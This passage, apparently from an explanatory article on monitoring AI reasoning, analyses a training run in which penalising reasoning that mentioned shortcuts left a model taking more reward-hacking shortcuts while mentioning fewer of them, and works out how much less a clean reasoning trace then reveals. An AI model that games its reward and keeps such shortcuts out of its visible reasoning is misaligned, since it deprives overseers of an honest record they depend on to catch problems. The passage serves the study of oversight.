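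If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, 1,000 shortcuts at the start became 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while mentioned ones fell only from 888 to about 801. The 61% fall in wording that mentions shortcuts greatly exaggerates even the decline in mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the model came to mention them more briefly. Such wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

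Reasoning remained useful evidence even in the damaged run, since the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, but the absence of a mention became less informative. Suppose one solution in ten contains a shortcut and the reasoning never mentions a shortcut when there isn't one. At the start of the run, reasoning with no mention would lower the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 1.2%. By the end, it would lower the chance only to 3.9%.

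Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The result also means that an analyst needs the training record to show whether training ever scored the reasoning, since this can't be determined from the text alone. Without that information, nobody can tell how much to trust reasoning that shows no sign of a problem.
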